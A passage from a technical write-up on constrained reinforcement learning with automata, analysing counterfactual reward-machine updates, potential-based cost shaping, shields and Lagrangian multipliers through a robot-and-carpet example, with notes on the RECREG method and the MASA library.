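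An agent whose data contain no violations can therefore still learn a nonzero cost. The planning agent in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* could not, because its cost model had to learn from observed costs. However, the robot must have stepped on the carpet at least once in an automaton state where doing so was harmless. For a rule such as "never touch the stove", the automaton has only one state besides violation, and touching the stove in that state breaks the rule, so the agent can learn the cost only by touching the stove.

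The same transition can also update the reward estimates, because the reward in the house depends only on the squares. In RECREG, the learner has to apply the shield's test separately for each supposed automaton state. A clean crossing earns 10, but the task policy's estimate for a wet crossing should move toward 0, because the shield would have rejected that action.

### Why the synthetic samples are valid

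When the agent takes action a in product state (s, q), the environment draws s′ from P(s′ | s, a), which does not depend on q. For any supposed state q̄, the average target is therefore

Σ P(s′ | s, a) [ c(q̄, L(s′)) + γ V(s′, δ(q̄, L(s′))) ]

where the sum runs over s′, and c(q̄, L(s′)) is the cost of reading that label in q̄. This is the right-hand side of the Bellman equation for action a in (s, q̄). Each synthetic sample thus has the same distribution as a real transition from (s, q̄), and the values that solve the equation stay the same.

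The argument fails if the learner uses s′ to choose which automaton states to update. Suppose a robot heading for the mat slips onto the carpet 10% of the time, whether its feet are wet or dry. The true cost of heading for the mat with wet feet is then 0.1. If a programmer saves computation by keeping only the synthetic samples that contain a violation, the estimate will converge to 1. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using only the agent's current automaton state to choose which entries to update, before the environment draws s′.

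The samples from one transition also share the same s′, so a single unlucky slip raises the estimates for several automaton states together. This does not prevent convergence, which requires only that the error in each entry average out over time. A smaller problem arises when the robot bumps into a wall, because s′ = s and one synthetic update may change an entry that the next one uses. This bias vanishes as the learning rate falls, and the learner can avoid it by computing all the targets before changing the table.

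### The convergence theorem

Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that CRM with tabular Q-learning converges to an optimal policy if the agent visits every state-action pair infinitely often. Each synthetic experience follows the transition probabilities of the product, so Watkins and Dayan's 1992 convergence proof for Q-learning applies directly. That proof also requires bounded rewards and the same learning-rate conditions as RECREG's lemma.

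The theorem also applies to the critic of the lowest discounted cost, because minimising a cost is the same as maximising its negative. For the critic of a fixed policy, the same argument works with an average in place of the maximum. The critic with eventual discounting must still start at zero, and counterfactual updates do not change the entries that must stay at zero. This is because an action taken in (s, q̄) that keeps the agent safe has zero cost and leads to another safe state, whatever the real automaton state was.

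Counterfactual updates also make the visiting condition easier to meet. Each time the agent takes action a in environment state s, it updates the entry for a in s for every automaton state, so it only has to try every action in every environment state infinitely often, regardless of the automaton state. This also helps a learned shield recover from its mistakes. If the shield wrongly blocks a harmless action when the robot's feet are wet but allows it when they are clean, each attempt with clean feet also corrects the estimate for wet feet. The agent never tries an action that the shield blocks in every automaton state, so these updates can't correct that action's estimates.

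A learned model of the environment automatically shares data across automaton states. In the model-based mode of RECREG, Goodall and Belardinelli count transitions between environment states and ignore the automaton state, so every observed transition improves the risk predictions for all automaton states.

The argument also covers machines that count, if the counts are bounded. *Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) adds counters to the machine so it can follow rules such as "never cross the carpet wet more often than you have wiped your feet". Bester and colleagues cap the length of an episode, which also caps the counters and keeps the table finite. Their algorithm updates every combination of machine state and counter values, and the proof for Q-learning then applies as before. But the number of updates per transition grows quickly with the number of counters.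 If each counter can take 100 values, a two-state machine needs 200 updates with one counter and 20,000 with two. Bester and colleagues suggest looping only over counter values that have already occurred.

### When the automaton state affects the environment

The proof assumes that the environment behaves the same way in every automaton state. Suppose a robot heading for the mat slips onto the carpet 20% of the time when its feet are wet and never when they are dry. If three quarters of the moves toward the mat are made with dry feet, counterfactual updates pool them with the wet moves, and the estimated risk for wet feet settles at 5% instead of 20%. A shield with a 10% threshold would then allow the action. The error depends on how often the robot is dry, so it changes as the policy changes.

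Corazza and colleagues study environments where such dependence is the main problem. Once a certain sequence of events occurs, the transition probabilities switch permanently from one set to another. The agent cannot see the switch, but it learns an automaton that predicts it. An observed transition then updates only the automaton states that have the same transition probabilities as the current automaton state. With this restriction, each sample is again valid and Q-learning converges.

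The restriction can remove much of the benefit. Corazza and colleagues tested it in a gridworld about gene therapy and in a traffic-signal task. In the gridworld, the agent soon learns to trigger the switch. Only one automaton state has the new probabilities, so each transition after the switch updates only that state. Over the first 100,000 steps, a transition updated an average of 1.9 automaton states in the gridworld and 5.6 in the traffic task. Average returns rose by 4.2 and 14.8 points respectively.

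Their agent may also misjudge which probabilities apply while it is still learning the automaton, and then update a whole group of states with a sample from the wrong distribution. These errors do not affect the limit, because the automaton almost surely becomes correct after finitely many revisions, and Q-learning converges from any starting values. But learning does not correct a designer's mistaken belief that wet feet don't matter.

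Adding wetness to the environment state makes the samples valid again but leaves no useful experience to share between automaton states. The synthetic samples would describe impossible situations, in which the environment state records dry feet and the automaton records wet ones.

The same failure is harder to notice when the environment state omits something relevant. Suppose the battery level affects how well the robot steers but is not part of the state. A robot with dry feet has made the detour to the mat and has less charge left, so its transitions misrepresent how a robot that has just left the puddle would move.

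### Episodes that end on a violation

Many simulators stop an episode when the agent breaks the rule. Counterfactual updates should then treat the transition as terminal only for the assumed automaton states in which its label causes a violation. Toro Icarte et al. and Bester et al. both test for termination separately in each synthetic experience.

Suppose the charger is one square beyond the carpet. A robot with wet feet steps on the carpet, and the simulator stops. With clean feet, it could have reached the charger and earned 10 at the next step, so the clean crossing is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the programmer copies the simulator's "finished" signal to every sample, the target for the clean crossing is 0. When the robot really does cross with clean feet, the simulator continues, but the sample for wet feet should still end at the carpet. Otherwise its target may include the reward from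 a charger that the robot would never have reached.

The critic with eventual discounting counts a violation as lasting forever, so each violation has a total cost of 1/(1 − γ). If real violations end the episode with a target of 1 and synthetic ones use the full total, the same entry receives conflicting targets of 1 and 100 at γ = 0.99. The learner can avoid this by using 1/(1 − γ) for both.

The simulator must also return the state the step reached, not the first state of the next episode, because samples in which the episode continues need the value of the reached state. If the violation itself changes the outcome, for example because a wet robot short-circuits on the carpet, then s′ is not where a dry robot would have ended up. The transition is then valid only for automaton states in which the same thing would have happened.

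### Wrong labels

CRM uses the label to compute every cost. Suppose the robot crosses the carpet with clean feet and its sensor misses the carpet. Ordinary Q-learning is unaffected, because the cost is 0 with or without the label. CRM also updates the estimate for wet feet, where it wrongly records a cost of 0. In an automaton with ten states, one missed label can produce ten wrong targets.

In *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels*, Parać, Nodari and colleagues (2024) consider perfect labels an unrealistic assumption, since robot sensors are seldom perfect. They describe each sensor by its sensitivity, the probability that it detects a fact that holds, and its specificity, the probability that it does not report a fact that does not hold. With a sensitivity of 0.9, the estimate for crossing wet converges to 0.9 instead of 1. With a specificity of 0.99, a robot that takes 50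 steps with wet feet and never touches the carpet would still appear to break the rule in about 39% of runs, because each step can trigger a false alarm.

Ordinary Q-learning has the same long-run bias if it computes costs from the same labels. CRM makes the errors coincide across automaton states, so they cancel more slowly. CRM also cannot make full use of an independent cost signal, such as a person's reports of wet footprints, because that signal gives the cost only for the real automaton state.

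CRM is less sensitive to mistakes in tracking the automaton state. If the sensor misses the puddle, the automaton stays in "clean" even though the robot's feet are wet, and the robot may choose a bad action. The synthetic samples are unaffected, because CRM assigns each one a starting state regardless of the tracked state.

Parać and colleagues replace the single label with probabilities. They use Bayes' rule to compute how likely each fact is given the sensor reading, and the agent maintains a belief over automaton states. Suppose the robot is on the carpet in 2% of steps, and the sensor has the sensitivity and specificity above. When the sensor detects carpet, the probability that the robot is on it is then about 65%.

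Weighting the cost by that probability may not make the critic more accurate. For a wet step that always ends on the carpet, the average target would be about 0.58, which is worse than the 0.9 from the raw readings. This is because the 2% prior does not account for how often this action leads to the carpet. A prior specific to each state and action would solve this, but the agent would first have to learn it.

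### On-policy methods

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is an on-policy method, meaning it improves a policy using actions that policy has just chosen. PPO-Lagrangian, which adds a multiplier for the cost, cannot use the synthetic samples directly, because the policy chose the action for (s, q) and might have chosen a different one in (s, q̄).

A Q-critic avoids this difficulty because it estimates the cost of a given action, regardless of why the agent took it. Its target averages over the next actions the policy would take in (s′, q̄′).

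PPO usually trains a V-critic instead, which estimates the average cost of a state over the policy's actions. Suppose that in the hall the policy goes to the carpet 90% of the time with clean feet and 10% of the time with wet feet, and otherwise goes to the mat. The correct cost of (hall, wet) is 0.1, but a V-critic trained on transitions from the clean state would learn 0.9 for the same state.

The learner can correct this by weighting each sample by π(a | s, q̄) / π(a | s, q), the ratio of the action's probabilities in the supposed and real states. The weights are 1/9 for the carpet and 9 for the mat, and the weighted average is 0.9 × 1/9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 × 0 = 0.1. However, large weights make the estimate noisy, and weighting cannot account for actions the policy never takes in the real state. If the clean policy always went to the carpet, the weighted reward of (hall, wet) would be 0.1 ×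 10 = 1, although the correct value is 8.29.

PPO also usually combines rewards and costs over many steps, so every later action needs its own weight. These weights are multiplied together, and a weight of 1.5 at each of 20 steps gives a product of more than 3,000. A more practical design trains a Q-critic for cost on the synthetic samples and trains the policy only on its real states. The policy update then compares each action's estimated cost with the policy's average estimated cost.

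### Neural networks

Toro Icarte and colleagues combine CRM with DQN and DDPG, two off-policy methods that use neural networks. The agent adds the synthetic experiences to its replay buffer, a store of past transitions it trains on. Even without the synthetic experiences, DQN is not guaranteed to converge to an optimal policy.

In a table, extra samples for one entry do not affect the others, but a network fits all its samples together, so their proportions affect its estimates. In an extreme case, the network cannot tell wet feet from clean ones and has to give a single estimate for stepping onto the carpet. The correct values are 1 for wet feet and 0 for clean ones. If the network trains on real crossings and 5% of them are wet, the least-squares estimate is 0.05. If it trains on one sample for each of the two states, the estimate is 0.5. A shield with a 10% threshold would allow every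 crossing in the first case and none in the second.

The shift may help with safety because it gives more weight to dangerous states that the agent seldom enters. But it also gives weight to states that cannot occur. The robot is never on the mat with wet feet, yet every step from the mat adds a sample for that case, which uses some of the network's capacity. Using a separate network for each automaton state keeps the samples for one state from affecting the fit for another, though Toro Icarte and colleagues found this more complicated to implement. Weighting the samples by how often each product state really occurs would restore the original proportions.

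The network must also take the automaton state as a separate input. Goodall and Belardinelli's version of RECREG for image observations has no such input. It uses DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment, and the model's recurrent memory tracks the rule along with everything else. A learner cannot change "clean" to "wet" in that memory and leave the rest unchanged, so CRM does not apply to it directly.

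### Fixed and changing multipliers

Counterfactual updates change neither the product nor its costs, so the constrained-optimal policy stays the same. Whether the learner still finds it is a separate question. For a fixed multiplier λ and a shared discount factor, r − λc is an ordinary reward, so the CRM theorem applies. At λ = 1.9, a clean crossing gives a target of 10 − 1.9 = 8.1 for crossing wet. This equals the value of going to the mat, so the two routes are still tied, and the robot still has to randomise between them to reach the constrained optimum.

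When λ changes during training, the agent should store reward and cost separately, because a stored value of r − λc would use an outdated λ. The agent should also measure the cost for the multiplier's update only on real steps. A robot that always dries its feet first never breaks the rule, but each of its runs produces one synthetic violation. If the agent counted these violations, the measured cost would be about 1 per run, above the limit of 0.09, so λ would keep rising indefinitely.

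The convergence theorems for CRM and its variants assume a fixed reward function, so they do not cover a multiplier, a policy and a critic that all change together. In the tabular case, counterfactual updates still add no bias of their own, because each synthetic sample is valid for the agent's current policy and multiplier. The difficulty comes from the critic's target, which keeps changing. Near λ = 1.9, a tiny change in the multiplier can switch the greedy policy from the mat to the carpet, and the correct cost of leaving the puddle then jumps from 0 to 0.9.

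RECREG's proof allows the backup policy, the set of allowed actions and the task policy's estimates to change together. Once the shield's decisions have all become correct, the task policy learns from a fixed equation. Counterfactual updates fit into this proof if each one uses the cost and the shield decision of its own automaton state. A multiplier, however, may keep changing by ever smaller amounts, so the equation may never become fixed.

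A proof for the multiplier would more likely resemble the one for ACQL, with the multiplier changing most slowly. It would also have to handle the jump at the tie, for example by requiring the policy to change smoothly with its estimates. Such a proof would still not cover PPO-Lagrangian with neural networks, because its critic is not a table.

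## Theory: when charging for nearness to a violation leaves the solution unchanged

Cost shaping changes the costs, whereas counterfactual updates keep them the same and learn more from each step. With shaping, a robot with clean feet incurs a cost as soon as it steps into a puddle and receives a negative cost when it dries its feet. The critic can therefore learn that puddles matter before the robot has ever broken the rule. But the constraint limits the total cost, so these added costs, positive and negative, must not change which policies meet the limit.

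### Charges and refunds that cancel

Shaping starts from a potential Φ(z), a number assigned to each product state, usually higher for states nearer to a violation. Goodall and Belardinelli credit the idea to a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell, *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, which showed that a shaping term of a certain form leaves the optimal policies for a reward unchanged. Quint and colleagues add the same term to a cost:

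c′ = c + β [ γΦ(z′) − Φ(z) ]

Here c′ is the shaped cost and β sets the size of the shaping term. Entering state z′ at step t adds a charge of βγΦ(z′), which the discount for that step multiplies by γᵗ. Leaving z′ one step later brings a refund of βΦ(z′), multiplied by γᵗ⁺¹. The two amounts are equal, so they cancel. Over a run from z₀ to z_T, only the first refund and the last charge remain:

shaped total = unshaped total + β [ γᵀΦ(z_T) − Φ(z₀) ]

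The last charge is zero if the potential is zero where the run ends. In a run that never ends it shrinks to nothing, provided that γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. In both cases

C′(π) = C(π) − βΦ(z₀)

for every policy π. If the start state is random, Φ(z₀) is the average potential over start states.

Suppose γ = 0.9, β = 1, and the potentials are 0.2 for "clean", 0.5 for "wet" and 0 for "violation", which ends the run. A robot starts clean, steps into a puddle and then steps onto the carpet.

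| Step | Cost | Shaping term | Shaped cost | Shaped cost, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean to wet | 0 | 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| wet to violation | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 |

The discounted cost is 0.9 without shaping and 0.7 with it, and the difference is the potential of "clean". With shaping, the violation adds a cost of only 0.5 because the robot already incurred part of the cost at the puddle.

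### Moving the limit

Shaping lowers every policy's cost by βΦ(z₀), so the limit must fall by the same amount, from d to d − βΦ(z₀). Suppose the limit is 0.8 and a policy always takes the path in the table. Its true cost of 0.9 exceeds the limit, but its shaped cost of 0.7 does not. The shaped cost must instead be compared with 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, which it exceeds.

The equal shift is a stronger property than an unchanged best policy, and a constrained problem needs it. Doubling every cost also leaves the cheapest policy unchanged. But a robot that crosses the carpet wet in one run out of ten would then have a cost of 0.18 instead of 0.09, and would fail a limit of 0.09 that it used to meet. The constrained-optimal policy is often neither the cheapest policy nor the one with the highest return, so the policies in between must also stay at the same distance from the limit. With potential-based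 shaping and a moved limit d′, they do:

R(π) − λ(C′(π) − d′) = R(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

This holds for every policy and every multiplier, so neither the solution of the constrained problem nor its multiplier λ changes. In the house with the puddle, the robot starts with wet feet, and every cost falls by 0.5. The wet crossing then has a cost of 0.4 and the detour a cost of −0.5. Their penalised scores are 9 − 0.4λ and 7.29 + 0.5λ, which still tie at λ = 1.9.

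The limit of 0.09 becomes −0.41. If the designer leaves it at 0.09, the robot can cross wet in about 66% of runs instead of 10%. A negative limit is correct here, but software written for ordinary costs may not handle one. Clipping negative costs to zero would be worse, because it removes the refund for drying off. A robot that keeps stepping into a puddle and drying its feet would then accumulate a cost of 0.25 at every puddle.

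A simple safeguard is to train the critic on the shaped cost but update the multiplier by comparing the unshaped cost with the original limit. Quint and colleagues likewise report the violations that the test environment counts, because shaping changes the automaton's cost.

### What the shaped critic learns

The critic's values shift by the potential of the current state:

Q′(z, a) = Q(z, a) − βΦ(z)

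We can check this by substituting the shifted value into the Bellman equation for the shaped cost. The charge for entering z′ cancels the shift in the value of z′, leaving −βΦ(z). Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give this derivation for the best policy under a reward. It also works for the critic of the current policy and the critic of the lowest discounted cost. Since Φ(z) is the same for every action in z, the ranking of the actions does not change.

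The equation also implies that shaping amounts to giving the critic an initial guess. If a table of shaped estimates starts at zero, a table of ordinary estimates starts at βΦ(z) for every action, and both see the same transitions, then the two always differ by βΦ(z). With ordinary discounting, a table converges from any starting values, so a poor potential slows learning but does not change the result. A neural network is harder to start at chosen values, so shaping is the more practical way to give it the guess.

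The guess helps because it lets the critic distinguish between actions early. Suppose all shaped estimates start at 0 and the learning rate is 0.5. If a robot with clean feet steps into a puddle, the estimate for that action rises to 0.125. If it steps onto a dry square instead, the shaped cost is 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.02, and the estimate falls to −0.01. After the robot has tried each action once, stepping onto the dry square already has the lower estimate. Without shaping, both estimates would still be 0.

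The ideal potential would be the correct future cost of each state, because the initial guess would then be right. Nobody knows that cost in advance, so the published methods construct the potential from the structure of the automaton or the agent's past runs.

### The potentials in use

Quint and colleagues base the potential on the time until the next violation:

Φ(q) = (1/2)^( E[tᵥ(q)] / t_base )

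Here tᵥ(q) is the number of steps from automaton state q to a violation under the current policy, E is its average, and t_base is a baseline. The potential is 1 at a violation, 0.5 when the expected time equals the baseline, and close to 0 when a violation is far off. They set the baseline to the episode length divided by the cost limit. With 1,000 steps and a limit of 25 violations, the baseline is 40 steps, which is the average gap between violations for a policy that just meets the limit. A state that is on average 10 steps from a violation then has a potential of 0.84, and one 160 steps away has 0.06. They found that the exact baseline mattered little.

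The agent estimates the expected time to a violation from its own runs, so the potential reflects how it behaves. If the robot nearly always dries its feet before reaching the carpet, "wet" gets a low potential. Strictly, the expected time is infinite whenever some runs never reach a violation, so the implementer must choose how to count those runs. This choice affects only how useful the potential is, because the added costs cancel for any bounded potential.

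Another approach, which Goodall and Belardinelli take from work on reward machines, needs no data from the environment. They run value iteration on the automaton's states, repeatedly applying the Bellman update with a smaller discount factor than the agent's. In MASA, the software library they use, the violation state has a value of 10, and each transition away from it multiplies the value by 0.9. This amounts to assuming that the worst possible label always comes next, so "wet" counts as one step from a violation even if the carpet is at the other end of the building.

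Their other potential is the number of transitions on the shortest path from an automaton state back to the start state, and is infinite for the violation state. It encourages the agent to return to the start quickly. It was inspired by cycle experience replay, which Shah, Voloshin and colleagues (2024) developed in *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay* for maximising reward under constraints in linear temporal logic.

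MASA's code, as of June 2026, differs from this description in two ways. It measures the distance to the automaton state furthest from a violation, and it replaces infinity with the largest finite distance plus one. The first change makes no difference for the carpet rule, because "clean" is both the start state and the state furthest from a violation. If the automaton started in "wet" instead, the published potential would be 0 for "wet" and 1 for "clean", so shaping would add a negative cost when the robot stepped into a puddle and a positive cost when it dried its feet. These costs would still cancel, but the initial guess would be backwards.

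The table gives the potentials for the carpet rule. The first row assumes that a violation is on average 60 steps away from "clean" and 20 steps away from "wet", with a baseline of 40.

| Potential | clean | wet | violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected time to violation | 0.35 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Value iteration, in MASA | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |
| Shortest path to the start, as published | 0 | 1 | ∞ |
| Shortest path, in MASA | 0 | 1 | 2 |

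All of these depend only on the automaton state, so they give no warning when the automaton has only one state besides violation. For the rule "never touch the stove", the automaton state is the same whether the agent is across the room or about to touch the burner. Every step before the violation therefore has the same shaping term, −β(1 − γ)Φ, whatever the agent does. Six of the nine combinations of environment and rule in RECREG's tabular experiments have such an automaton.

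A designer can get around this by making the automaton track more. For a rule against touching hazards, Quint and colleagues turn the sensor reading for the nearest hazard into one of ten labels, so the automaton can track the agent's approach. The automaton state then repeats information already in the environment state, so counterfactual updates have little to share between automaton states. Alternatively, the potential can depend on the whole product state, for example on the robot's distance from the carpet while its feet are wet. The costs cancel in the same way, but MASA's shaping code accepts only automaton states.

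### Potentials at the end of an episode

If a run ends in a state whose potential is not zero, no later term cancels the last added cost, βγᵀΦ(z_T). Suppose the episode in the earlier example ended in the violation state, and that state had a potential of 1, as in Quint and colleagues' formula. The path from clean to wet to violation would then have a cost of 1.51 instead of 0.7. With the limit moved correctly, the violation would count as 1.71 instead of 0.9, making the constraint almost twice as strict as the designer intended.

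Safe endings cause a different problem. If the robot reaches its charger with clean feet and the potential there stays at 0.2, a run of T steps leaves a charge of 0.2 × 0.9ᵀ, which is 0.16 for two steps and 0.02 for twenty. The robot could therefore lower its cost by wandering around before it recharges, without making the run any safer.

Setting the potential to zero at every true ending, safe or not, solves both problems. If a time limit merely stops the run and the critic still uses its estimate for the last state, the potential should keep its normal value, because that estimate already includes −βΦ. But a total cost summed over the episode would still contain the leftover charge.

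This can go wrong in MASA's code. Its wrapper for real steps adds the shaping term every time, including on a violation, but MASA's *Q Learning Lambda* describes a version of Q-learning that subtracts a fixed multiple of the cost from the reward and ignores all future value after a violation. With the value-iteration potential and γ = 0.99, a wet crossing has a shaped cost of 1 + 9.9 − 9 = 1.9. The zero-potential rule would make it 1 − 9 = −8, because nothing follows the violation. No later step cancels the extra 9.9, so a violation has an effective cost of 10.9 instead of 1, and a penalty weight of 10 acts like one of 109.

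MASA has a separate cost function for counterfactual updates. Unlike the formula in its documentation, this function sets the shaping term to zero whenever a transition enters or leaves the violation state. A synthetic wet crossing therefore costs 1, and the violation counts as 10 because the function omits the final refund of 9. If a learner used both functions, the same table entry would have a target of 1.9 after a real violation and 1 after a synthetic one. The estimate would settle between the two, depending on how often the robot really breaks the rule.

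Both errors assign too much cost to violations, which makes the agent more cautious. But they also change the balance between cost and reward, so a penalty weight that works without shaping may be far too high with it.

Counterfactual updates and shaping are compatible if each synthetic sample uses the potentials of its own automaton states. In the original example, the real clean crossing at the charger would have a shaped cost of 0 − 0.2 = −0.2, and the synthetic wet crossing would have 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Copying the real sample's shaping term to the synthetic one would give 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 instead. The shift would depend on the robot's real automaton state and would not cancel.

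### Potentials that change during learning

A potential that depends on the policy has to change as the policy improves. Quint and colleagues update theirs only between episodes, so the charges and refunds still cancel within each episode, but the size of the shift changes from one episode to the next. Suppose the limit on true cost is 0.8 and the start state's potential falls from 0.5 to 0.1 as the agent becomes safer. The correct limit for shaped costs then rises from 0.3 to 0.7. If it stays at 0.3, the agent has to keep its true cost below 0.4, half the intended limit.

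The critic also falls out of date when the potential changes, because its estimates contain the old potential. They are then wrong by β times the difference between the old and new potentials. In a table, the learner can correct this exactly by adding βΦ_old(z) − βΦ_new(z) to every entry for state z, but a neural network has to relearn the difference. Shaped costs stored in a replay buffer also go out of date, so it is better to store the unshaped cost and the two automaton states, and to compute the shaping term when the learner draws the sample.

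If the potential function changes during an episode, the potential subtracted when the robot leaves a state may not match the one added when it entered. If the potential of "wet" is 0.5 when the robot enters and 0.8 when it leaves, 0.3 too much is subtracted from the robot's cost. MASA's wrapper prevents this by storing the potential it used on arrival and subtracting that stored value on the next step.

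*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* assumes a fixed potential. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) instead uses the agent's own current value estimate, which brings the potential closer to the ideal as the agent learns, and treats convergence as a separate problem. For costs, this design also breaks the equal shift. Suppose the potential is a fraction η of the shaped critic's own value V′, and learning has settled. Then V′ = V − ηV′, which gives

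V′ = V / (1 + η)

where V is the true future cost. With η = 0.5, a policy whose true cost is 0.9 has a shaped cost of 0.6, one with 0.09 has 0.06, and one with 0 has 0. The costs fall by 0.3, 0.03 and 0. The cheapest policy is still the cheapest, but subtracting one number from the limit no longer works. The designer has to divide the limit by 1.5 instead, and until learning has settled even that is only approximate.

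### Infinite potentials

The published shortest-path potential is infinite at a violation because the automaton has no path from there back to the start. Entering the violation state therefore has an infinite shaped cost, and any policy that risks a violation has an infinite expected cost. A limit such as 5% then allows no risk. Where some risk is unavoidable, for instance because the floor beside the carpet is slippery, every action may have the same infinite value, so the critic's values would not distinguish a 1% risk from a 90% one.

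If the agent then stays in the violation state, the next shaping term is γ∞ − ∞, which is undefined. A computer returns "not a number", and each update that uses this value spreads the error to another table entry.

MASA's finite replacement avoids this. The charge for entering the violation state then cancels if either the potential is zero when the episode ends there or the critic keeps learning from discounted steps inside the state. In the second case, with γ = 0.99, each further step in violation subtracts 1% of the potential from the cost, and the discounted subtractions add up to the original charge.

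### Critics that take a maximum

The shaping terms cancel only when the critic adds them up, and the finite-horizon critic instead takes the larger of the present cost and the later value. With potentials of 0.2 for clean, 0.5 for wet and 0 for violation, the path from clean to wet to violation has shaped costs of 0.25 and 0.5. The critic's value is the maximum, 0.5, although the violation is certain. If the robot goes from clean to wet and back to clean, the shaped costs are 0.25 and −0.32, so the value is 0.25 although nothing went wrong. A shield with a 5% threshold would therefore never let the robot step into a puddle.

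The critic that estimates the smallest safety margin has the same problem, because a minimum also keeps only one number. Subtracting a constant from the limit doesn't help in either case, because the error depends on the step at which the maximum or minimum occurs.

RECREG's equations avoid the problem by shaping only the backup policy's cost and leaving the finite-horizon critic's cost unshaped. An implementation has to keep the two costs separate. MASA's wrapper overwrites each step's recorded cost with the shaped one, so a learner that trained all its tables on the recorded cost would pass shaped costs to the finite-horizon critic. A designer can instead speed up that critic by initializing its tables with a guess, since the initial values don't change its equation or its single solution.

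### Shields and shifted values

A shield compares a critic's value with a fixed threshold, so the shift by βΦ(z) changes which actions it allows. Suppose the shield allows actions with a risk of up to 5%, and the critic's unshaped value is the probability of a violation. If the programmer shapes the critic but leaves the threshold at 0.05, the shield allows an action in "wet" if its true risk is at most 0.05 + 0.5, or 55%. In "clean", it allows a true risk of up to 25%. The potential is highest in the most dangerous states, so the shield is most permissive there.

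The programmer can correct this by adding βΦ(z) back to the critic's value before the comparison. Moving the threshold once, as for the cost limit, is not enough because the shield checks each state separately and the correction varies with the state. The cost limit applies to the whole run, so adjusting it requires only the potential of the start state.

The same correction applies to ProSh, whose shield compares a backup critic's values with the remaining cost budget. RECREG's model-free mode doesn't need it, because its shield checks the risk given by the unshaped finite-horizon critic.

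### When the critic and the shaping term discount differently

The cancellation depends on the critic and the shaping term using the same γ. Under eventual discounting, the critic does not discount steps outside the violation state. If the shaping term still contains γ, its sum over n such steps, with β = 1, is

Φ(zₙ) − Φ(z₀) − (1 − γ) [ Φ(z₁) + … + Φ(zₙ) ]

The first two terms usually remain after the others cancel. The last term is new. It lowers the total cost by (1 − γ)Φ for every step that ends in a state with potential Φ, and no later step cancels this reduction. Since the potential is highest near a violation, the agent gets the largest reduction by staying close to one.

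RECREG appears to combine eventual discounting, which it uses to update the backup policy, with the shaped cost in the paper's appendix, C + γv(q′) − v(q), where v is the potential. Goodall and Belardinelli do not discuss a conflict between the two; the conflict is inferred from their equations.

With the shortest-path potential and γ = 0.99, each step with wet feet earns a refund of 0.01, and each step with clean feet earns nothing. A violation costs 100 in total. If a robot can keep its feet wet at a risk of 0.005% per step, its refunds would total about 200 on average before it broke the rule, more than the violation costs. The backup policy would therefore keep the feet wet rather than dry them, even though a violation is then certain to happen eventually. If staying wet carries no risk, the refunds add up without limit, and the critic's estimates keep falling instead of converging.

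The effect is smaller in short episodes. Over 250 steps, the episode length in one of RECREG's gridworlds, a potential of 1 yields at most 2.5, which offsets a 2.5% risk of violation. This still matters for a backup policy that must keep total risk to a few per cent.

The available details of the code do not show whether it has this problem. Goodall and Belardinelli describe the backup policy's targets only as "cost-aware" in its documentation. The paper lists a discount factor of 0.95 or 0.99 for the backup policy, but this does not settle the question, because eventual discounting also needs a discount factor for steps in violation. If the code applies the factor at every step, shaping with the same factor is consistent, but the backup critic would undercount late violations.

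Even with ordinary discounting, the shaping wrapper and the critic can use different discount factors. MASA's wrapper uses 0.99 by default. If the critic uses 0.95, each step in a state with potential Φ adds an extra 0.04Φ to the cost, before discounting. The agent then avoids "wet" more than the true cost justifies, which is the opposite of the error under eventual discounting.

The same mismatch can affect the multiplier if its update compares the limit with an undiscounted total of shaped costs. Over an episode of 1,000 steps with an average potential of 0.5, a γ of 0.99 and β = 1, shaping would lower the measured cost by about 5, a fifth of the limit of 25 that Quint and colleagues used in their robot tasks. Measuring the unshaped cost avoids this as well.

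The natural correction for the backup critic is to use its discount in the shaping term. Outside the violation state, the term becomes Φ(z′) − Φ(z), so a loop from "wet" to "clean" and back adds zero. But the potential of the last state no longer shrinks over a long run. Shaping is also still equivalent to an initial guess, while the convergence proof for eventual discounting requires the estimates to start at zero. In the locked house, a potential of 0.2 for "clean" would leave the shaped estimate at 0, which corresponds to an estimated true cost of 0.2, even though no violation is possible.

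The shortest-path potential partly avoids this because it is zero in the start state. The critic can then reach the right values wherever the robot can safely get back to "clean" and stay there. It would still keep a false estimate of the risk for a wet robot locked in a room with neither a mat nor a carpet. To rule out such cases, the designer would have to know in advance where the robot can stay safe forever, which is part of what the critic is supposed to learn.

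## Theory: how many samples counterfactual updates save

Counterfactual updates save samples because every visit to an environment state s and action a counts for all automaton states. For the entry for a in (s, q), the number of updates rises by the factor

1 / (share of the visits to s and a on which the automaton is in q)

Suppose the robot has stepped from the hall onto the carpet 10,000 times, and its feet were wet 1% of those times. Ordinary Q-learning has updated the entry for wet feet 100 times. Counterfactual updates would have changed it on all 10,000 steps, giving it 100 times as many samples. The random error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so the error is about ten times smaller. The entry for clean feet gains almost nothing, because its count rises only from 9,900 to 10,000. Counterfactual updates therefore help most in automaton states that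 the agent seldom enters, which under a safety rule are often the dangerous ones.

### The least-visited entry

Theorems about Q-learning give this argument a formal basis. Let μ_min be the long-run share of steps that the agent spends on its least-visited pair of state and action. According to *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the number of samples needed to bring every entry within ε of its correct value grows, for small ε and apart from logarithms, as

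1 / ( μ_min (1 − γ)⁴ ε² )

*Sample Complexity of Asynchronous Q-Learning* (2020) adds that the dependence on 1/μ_min cannot in general be improved. Sharing adds up the visits over all automaton states. If the automaton can be in any of n states at each pair of environment state and action, μ_min rises at least n-fold, because the least-visited of n entries has at most 1/n of their combined visits.

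These theorems are about ordinary Q-learning, where each observation updates one entry in the Q-table, so applying them to counterfactual updates is an inference. They also require γ to be below 1 at every step, so they don't cover the critic with eventual discounting.

### RECREG's visit count

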